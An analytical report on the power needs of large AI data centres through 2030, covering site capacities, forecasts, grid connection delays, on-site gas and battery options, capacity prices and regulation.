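| Campus | IT power | Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
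| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, mainly because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's latest.

These sites were built very quickly. Builders started clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and the site had 239 MW of IT power by that October and 946 MW by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The estimate is partly based on the company's own filing for its stock-market listing, which gives the number of processors and megawatts for each phase.

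The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year (Epoch AI lists the dates and sites). These rates imply that computing per megawatt at the leading sites is rising by about 43% a year, close to the efficiency gains in the white paper. At that rate, an operator that replaced all its chips after five years could do six times as much computing with the same grid connection.

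Growth in the power capacity of the largest AI sites will probably slow before 2030. The largest campus under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of IT power when it is finished in spring 2028. If the single-site record kept doubling every ten months from 1,246 MW, it would reach 4,300 MW by the middle of that year. The biggest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, so a campus that large should already be visible, though an extension to an existing site could still appear in time.

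Fairwater Wisconsin would have roughly 2.7 GW of power, including cooling. That is enough for the 1–2 GW training run forecast for 2028, even if Microsoft and OpenAI used part of the site for other work. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need a bigger campus or several linked ones.

### What developers said they needed

The white paper lists plans that AI companies had announced or reporters had described by August 2025. Several of the dates have now passed:

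| Statement | Type | Power | Due | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, initial phase (Anthropic and Amazon) | Construction plan | 450 MW | 2025 | Met, with about 620 MW of IT power in December 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene, initial phase (OpenAI) | Construction plan | 200 MW | 2025 | Met, with about 210 MW of IT power in December 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene, full site (OpenAI) | Construction plan | 1.2 GW | 2026 | Nearly or fully met, with 824 MW of IT power |
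| Stargate UAE, initial phase (OpenAI) | Announcement | 200 MW | 2026 | Not due until the end of the year |
| Colossus 1 (Anthropic) | Contract | 340 MW of IT power | May 2026 | Signed |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Construction plan | 1.5 GW | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Frontier training clusters (Anthropic) | Forecast of need | 5 GW | 2027 | Not yet due |

The December 2025 figures are calculated from computing capacity, using the power per chip that Epoch AI later estimated for the same sites. Abilene appears a third short of its target because the 824 MW is IT power, while the target is total power. Including cooling would bring the site to between 1.0 and 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the last expansion at Abilene on 1 November, and the database projects no further growth there.

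These projects did far better than one would expect from the connection queues. But they were unusually secure, with rich backers and construction under way, so we can't assume the same success for the hundreds of gigawatts that other developers have requested. Plans change even for sites under construction. In late October Epoch AI cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39%, after expecting in June that the site would hold the computing record in late 2027.

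Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need linked clusters of 5 GW by 2027, but gave no concrete plan for building one. A training run of that size is unlikely by then. Power use would have to grow 3.2-fold a year from Grok 3's 150 MW to reach 5 GW by the end of 2027, which is faster than the top of the white paper's range. Today, a 5 GW run would also need most of the capacity of the world's five largest campuses, which belong to five different companies.

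In late 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It later estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.1 million in August and passed 1.4 million a few weeks before the end of the year. The forecast was therefore correct, but Epoch AI also made the estimate used to check it.

### RAND's 327 gigawatts

In one of the highest forecasts for AI as a whole, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, says that the world's AI data centres could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. They needed about 21 GW in 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecoms agency.

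RAND's projections have been roughly right so far. Its figures of 21 GW in 2025 and 68 GW in 2027 imply 38 GW at the end of 2026, assuming a constant percentage growth rate. In September Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites it now tracks hold 44–50% and other sites use similar chips, the world's AI data centres have a total capacity of 41 to 46 GW, including cooling. RAND also expected a single training site to need 1 GW by 2028. The New Carlisle campus passed that level in October 2026, more than a year early, though outsiders don't know whether a single training run has ever used all of it.

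RAND's 2030 figure of 327 GW is less plausible. It exceeds the 240 GW that the IEA expects for all data centres. Reaching it from 68 GW in three years would mean adding 86 GW a year, but memory supply limits new AI servers to about 25 GW a year through 2027. New factories would have to more than double that limit almost immediately. RAND's method extends exponential growth in chip supply, which works well for a year or two but is a poor guide to growth over five years.

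EPRI's total is much lower, at over 100 GW worldwide and 50 GW in the United States. It starts from 10 GW in 2025 and applies several growth rates. If installed computing keeps growing as it has, the world total in 2030 is 120 GW. If AI investment grows by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence projected, the total is 60 GW. The 60 GW estimate already looks too low, since the world seems to have at least 40 GW now and, in the IEA's Base Case, the industry adds about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030.

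If 100 GW is available worldwide, a 4 GW training run would use 4% of it and a 16 GW run would use 16%. The larger share is hard to imagine while several companies are competing for the same chips.

### China has power but few chips

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which then had 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Its IT power was 18% of Colossus 2's (170 MW against 946 MW). The gap in computing is wider than the gap in power because Huawei's chips do only about 40% as much computing per watt.

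Electricity doesn't seem to be limiting the site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the substation can supply 304 MW, well above the present load. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding district. Spare racks are normal in a growing district, so they are only weak evidence of a chip shortage.

Better evidence comes from Huawei itself, whose rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not make enough chips even for China (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold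 to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of the memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

DeepSeek's plans depend on the same factories. It intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, at a site that could eventually draw a gigawatt, according to TechNode (2026). The chips would need about 290 MW at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger, and would provide some 78,000 H100-equivalents, around 5% of what Colossus 2 has now. DeepSeek plans to use them to answer users' requests, not to train models.

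Estimates for Chinese sites are less certain than for American ones, because analysts can infer from cooling equipment how much power a building can use, but not which chips are inside. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its estimate of computing at Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its guess about the chips, while its power estimate hardly changed. An error of that size at Horinger would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

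### If the power doesn't arrive

Suppose a developer plans a 200-day run at 4 GW in 2030 and can get only 2 GW. It has several ways to cope, which the growth rates above put in rough proportion:

- It could train for 400 days instead of 200. That is close to the 14–15 months after which a later start would overtake it.
- It could train with half the computing. While compute grows 4.2-fold a year, this puts the developer about six months behind the trend.
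- It could wait for better chips. At 42% a year, efficiency takes two years to double.
- It could rely on better training methods. If these keep cutting the computing needed threefold a year, they would make up for the missing half in about eight months, but rivals would have them too.
- It could take the other 2 GW from research or from serving users.

Using several sites would help if the shortage were local, and would do nothing if power were short everywhere.

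Taking capacity from other uses is the quickest remedy. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, and less than two years after it opened, Anthropic contracted for the whole site. A developer can also reassign capacity within its own fleet. Serving users doesn't need one large cluster, so the company can move that work to smaller sites and keep the biggest campuses for training. Moving 2 GW from customers to a training run reduces revenue, because the company has to turn some customers away, answer more slowly or offer them smaller models.

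Research is easier to cut in the short term because customers don't notice. But developers use experiments to find better training methods that would make up for a smaller run, so a long shortage would also slow progress by limiting those experiments. Most developers would probably protect their largest run for as long as they could, and users would feel a moderate power shortage first, through higher prices and tighter usage limits.

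## Can enough power be built and connected in time?

Power companies can probably supply the roughly 1,000 TWh that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030, partly because that forecast already allows for delays. Many projects will still open late. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. Developers can shorten the wait by generating their own electricity or agreeing to use less when the grid is short of power.

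### Two years for the building, five or more for the power

| What a developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–3 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years in advanced economies |

These are IEA figures from 2025 and 2026. *Electricity 2026* (IEA, 2026) gives a wider range of 5 to 15 years for new grid infrastructure worldwide, including planning and permits.

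Some of the work can happen in parallel. A developer who started everything in January 2027 could have a finished building by the end of 2028 and a transformer a year later. But a new turbine would arrive in about 2032, and the grid connection would be ready between 2032 and 2037.

Connections take so long because the utility first has to study how the new load would affect the grid, and may then have to build a substation or a line. On Energy, a newsletter by an analyst at Enverus, describes the firm's study of 5,901 completed transmission upgrades in four markets. One upgrade in ten took longer than 54 to 62 months, depending on the market, not counting the time for the application and studies.

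Grid operators can increase the capacity of existing lines much sooner. Dynamic line rating, which adjusts a line's limit to the weather, adds 20–30% and takes one or two years to install. Replacing the wires with better ones adds 50–100% and takes three or four years. According to the IEA, though, dynamic line rating could cover only 5–15% of the world's grid, and new wires only 1–5%.

The main obstacle differs by region. In the United States it is connecting to the grid and, increasingly, generating enough power. In Europe it is mostly the grid connection, and the American solution of burning gas on site is too expensive there. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power would cost $190–300 per megawatt-hour in Europe, while EU industrial customers pay an average of about $150 for grid electricity. In China, chips are scarcer than electricity, as Huawei's half-used substation at Horinger suggests.

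### Building a power plant on site

In April 2026 the IEA counted over 100 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting about 180 GW planned or under construction there.

The IEA used satellite images to check 63 of these plants, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, developers had not started work on 75% of that capacity. They had begun preparing the site for 10% and had put up visible structures for another 11%. Only about 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier.

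An on-site plant needs spare turbines because data centres aim for power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time, because it breaks down and needs maintenance. Take a site that draws a constant 1 GW from 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. If the turbines fail independently, the chance that at least ten are working gives these results:

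| Turbines | Total capacity | Time per year with less than 1 GW available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | About 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

The IEA estimates that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. A site needs less spare capacity if its turbines are smaller, because losing one removes less power, and more if they are less reliable. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so a site may also need diesel generators or stored liquid fuel.

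This makes the electricity expensive. The IEA puts the cost at $180–220 per megawatt-hour with turbines available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a 1 GW site that averages 70% of its maximum, an extra $140 per megawatt-hour adds about $860 million a year. That is only about 2% of the data centre's $40–50 billion cost, so a developer would pay it to open several years earlier.

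The harder problem is getting the turbines. Manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year, and customers in the United States alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Only a tenth of those orders were clearly for powering data centres directly, though utilities in states with many data centres placed many of the others.

Some of the turbine backlog may disappear. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had commitments for 116 GW of turbines in mid-2026, but On Energy reports that only 53 GW were firm orders. The other 63 GW were reservations, which hold a place in the factory's schedule and have been growing as a share of the total. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028. At that rate, the firm orders would take just over two years to fill and the whole list almost five. If many reservations lapse, a developer at the back of the line could get a turbine much earlier.

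The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. After allowing for spare turbines, this could serve 9 to 20 GW of demand, or 8–17% of the 120 GW of data-centre capacity that the world is due to add. The low end looks realistic, because tracked plants that were complete or had begun site preparation by February 2026 already totalled about 13 GW. The high end would require about twice that.

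Some developers want on-site power only until the grid connection arrives. One site in Tennessee started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them back once it had a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries. The turbines can then serve as backup.

### What batteries and nuclear contracts can add by 2030

An AI site may need batteries even when it has plenty of power, because thousands of accelerators can start or stop calculating at the same moment. In one case the IEA cites, power demand at part of an AI training site rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A 30 MW gas turbine that can change its output by 50% of capacity a minute would need about a minute and a half to follow, while a battery can respond almost at once.

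Data centres had about 5 GW of dedicated battery storage in 2025, not counting the short-duration batteries that cover power cuts. The IEA expects 20–25 GW by 2030. Batteries can supply a site during a few hours of high demand on the grid, which can help it get a connection sooner.

Nuclear contracts will add much less new power by 2030 than their headline capacity. The IEA counts 7.1 GW of contracts between AI-related companies and conventional nuclear plants from 2024 to early 2026. Many of these reactors are already running, so their contracts mainly change who buys the electricity, and other customers have to get theirs elsewhere. Restarting closed reactors does add supply. Microsoft has contracted for about 835 MW from Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, which its owner hopes to restart in 2027.

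Technology companies have also signed agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. The first commercial reactors should start operating around 2030, and most of the agreements lack firm financing. These reactors therefore barely affect a forecast for 2030, though they could matter a great deal in the following decade.

### Using less power for a few hours

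Grids are built to meet demand in the busiest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity in most others. In California, average demand is about 55% of the peak, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026). A data centre that cuts its use during the busiest hours can therefore join a grid that couldn't supply its full demand all year round.

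Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much room there is in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions that cover about 95% of US peak demand. To each region they added a constant new load, which had to cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's usual seasonal peak. The more electricity the new customers were willing to give up, the more of them would fit:

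| Share of annual electricity given up | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | New load that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

Most cuts would be partial and last about two hours on average. Even the lowest figure, 76 GW, is more than the 65 GW that Wilson and colleagues think US data centres are likely to add by 2030.

The study leaves out power lines, which is its most serious limitation. A region may have enough power plants for a new campus but no line that can carry the electricity there. Broadband Breakfast reports that Norris, who now works for Google, agrees that flexibility solves the shortage of generation but not of transmission. He suggests that equipment that disconnects large customers within seconds of a fault could free roughly 20 GW of transmission capacity in California. The study also assumes that the plants that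 met past peaks will still be running.

It is also unclear how much computing operators can postpone. Google has announced about 1 GW of demand response across its US data centres, mostly from training, which it can delay or move to another site. Chatbot users, however, expect immediate answers. Berkeley Lab expects training to account for only about 20% of AI server power in 2030, so many sites would need batteries or backup generators to make large cuts in the power they draw from the grid.

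In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI used software it sells to cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while keeping the most urgent jobs running. A cluster of that size draws less than a thousandth of a gigawatt. The trial shows that the method works, but not that hundreds of large sites would all respond on a hot afternoon.

Occasional cuts cost little compared with waiting for a connection. Suppose a 1 GW data centre costs $45 billion and its owner has to recover that in five years, or $9 billion a year. Giving up 0.25% of its computing would waste about $22 million a year. Waiting a year to connect would waste up to $9 billion if the chips were already in the building.

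Such connections are becoming more common. The IEA calls them "non-firm" and estimates that they could let 750–900 GW of advanced projects join grids worldwide, including solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres. In the United States, federal regulators have told PJM to offer new services to customers that sit beside a generator and can limit how much power they take from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

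### Who pays?

In PJM, for example, data centres can raise other people's bills before opening. PJM's capacity auctions pay power plants to be available about three years later, so demand forecasts affect prices now. Because all winning plants receive the same price, a small shortage can make the entire supply more expensive.

The capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the energy supplier Shipley Energy. It then hit a cap in each of the next three auctions, reaching $325 for 2028/29. At that price, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year, up from $11 million at the 2024/25 price. Even so, the latest auction, which fell 6,831 MW short, attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades.

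PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Broadband Breakfast mistakes that 46% for data centres' share of energy use. The IEA says delays in connecting new power plants and a rule change that gave gas plants less credit for being available also contributed to the high prices. The monitor has criticised the auction's design as too sensitive to modelling assumptions.

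High prices can bring in new supply where developers are able to build it. In the neighbouring Midcontinent region, summer capacity prices reached a record $666.50 per megawatt-day for 2025/26. A year later, suppliers offered 3.4% more capacity, much of it solar, and the year's average price fell by more than 40%.

A new data centre can also lower other customers' electricity rates. In a model the Brattle Group developed with the Energy Systems Integration Group, a utility with 3 GW of demand adds a 500 MW customer. Other customers' rates fall by up to about 6% if the new customer pays more than it adds to the utility's costs, and rise by up to about 9% if it pays less, as one of the researchers explained to Volts.

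An invented example gives the same range. A utility has to collect $2 billion a year from its existing customers, and a new data centre would pay $200 million a year on top of the cost of the electricity it uses:

| Situation | Added cost per year | New customer pays | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid has spare capacity | $80 million | $200 million | 6% less |
| The utility needs new plants and lines | $380 million | $200 million | 9% more |
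| Spare capacity, but the customer never arrives | $80 million | Nothing | 4% more |
| The same, with an 80% minimum bill | $80 million | $160 million | 4% less |

Minimum bills protect other customers when a data centre opens late or uses less power than it promised. They do little when the data centre opens on time but the price it pays is too low. Regulators then have to raise that price or make the data centre pay for the new equipment directly.

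Evidence from individual states is mixed on whether data centres raise other customers' electricity bills. North Dakota had spare generation, and its prices fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation while demand grew by almost 40%. Georgia Power, the main utility in Georgia, says its contracts with large customers will save other customers about $950 million a year from 2029, but the state's regulatory staff warned that the new power plants could add around $20 a month to household bills. Oregon approved new rates in July 2026 that raised Portland General Electric's charges for data centres by an average of 29% and cut household rates by 1.3%.

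The national effect on electricity prices seems modest so far. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited by Shipley Energy, estimate that existing data centres have raised wholesale prices by 2–6%. Wholesale power makes up about half of a retail bill, so this would add 1–3% to what customers pay, before any capacity or grid charges.

### New connection rules and local opposition

In June 2026 the federal regulator, FERC, opened proceedings against all six regional grid operators it oversees, which include PJM but not Texas's ERCOT. It ordered each one to defend its rules for large customers or propose better ones. The orders cover how operators study applications, who pays for new lines, and what services flexible customers can buy. They also cover data centres that share a site with a power plant and new plants built near large customers.

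FERC's authority is limited. It regulates transmission between states, while the states decide where companies can build and who may sell them electricity. The orders also leave existing contracts unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Accelerating Grid Access For Large Loads*. PJM wanted to cut off large customers first in a shortage if they had not brought new generation to match their demand. In October FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

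PJM proposed a different reform on 16 November. It would study new power plants and customers of 50 MW or more together in a single 12-month process, which PJM says should be twice as fast as the current one. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. The results would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest. A project that needed one of the slower grid upgrades would get its full connection in 2033 or 2034, so the reform can do little for such projects before 2030. PJM's new services for flexible customers could help sooner, as PJM has asked to start them in March 2027.

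The other operators' proposals focus on flexible demand, customers that supply their own capacity, and clearer cost information, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Consumer advocates from five states had already complained in July that FERC's order to PJM did not settle who should pay for upgrades to the wider network.

Local opposition can stop a project that has power and funding. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, according to a count cited by the IEA. At $40–50 billion per gigawatt, those projects would total only 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if they included conventional sites, which cost less per gigawatt.

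In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) counts community acceptance, along with energy supply and business fundamentals, among AI companies' serious challenges. A pause in one state mostly moves projects elsewhere, but a pause of several years in Virginia or Texas would probably lower the national forecast.

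### Where the electricity will come from

In April 2026, the IEA expected power plants to generate just over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, including electricity lost in the grid. Renewables would supply about 360 TWh, gas 340 TWh and nuclear nearly 120 TWh. Coal would supply around 20% of the total, mainly in China.

Coal and gas supply about 60% of the electricity that data centres use, even though renewables make up almost half of the electricity in their purchase agreements, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can buy as much solar power over a year as its data centre consumes, but the site will still rely on other power plants at night.

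The IEA's November outlook projects that emissions from the coal and gas that supply data centres will rise by 70% by 2030. Their electricity use would roughly double over the same period, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about a sixth. The IEA's April report projected about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, or 2% of global emissions from electricity generation. More on-site gas generation would raise that figure.

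### If the demand doesn't come

Five technology companies account for most of the spending. Their capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. They used to pay for data centres out of their earnings, but AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors are warier of the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. A fund that holds their shares lost over 43% of its value in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

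About 20% of the $3.9 trillion of investment in the IEA's Base Case is for energy, including power plants, grids and backup equipment. If AI earns less than investors hope, some of this equipment will still be useful:

| Investment | Use if AI demand falls short |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | Little, because they age within about five years |
| A line to one remote campus | Little, unless another large customer moves in |
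| Large gas plants | Some, but customers may pay for decades for plants that seldom run |
| Small on-site turbines | Fair, since owners can move or sell them |
| Transformers | Good while they remain scarce |
| Grid batteries, solar and wind farms | Good, because they replace fuel that other plants would burn |
| Upgrades to crowded power lines | Good, because other customers need them too |

The risk also depends on how much other demand is growing nearby. In PJM's 2025 forecast, peak demand rises by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centres account for 30 GW of that. If those data centres weren't built, almost nobody else would need the new plants. In California, data centres account for only about a quarter of the growth expected over the coming decades, so electric cars and heat pumps could eventually use most of what utilities had built.
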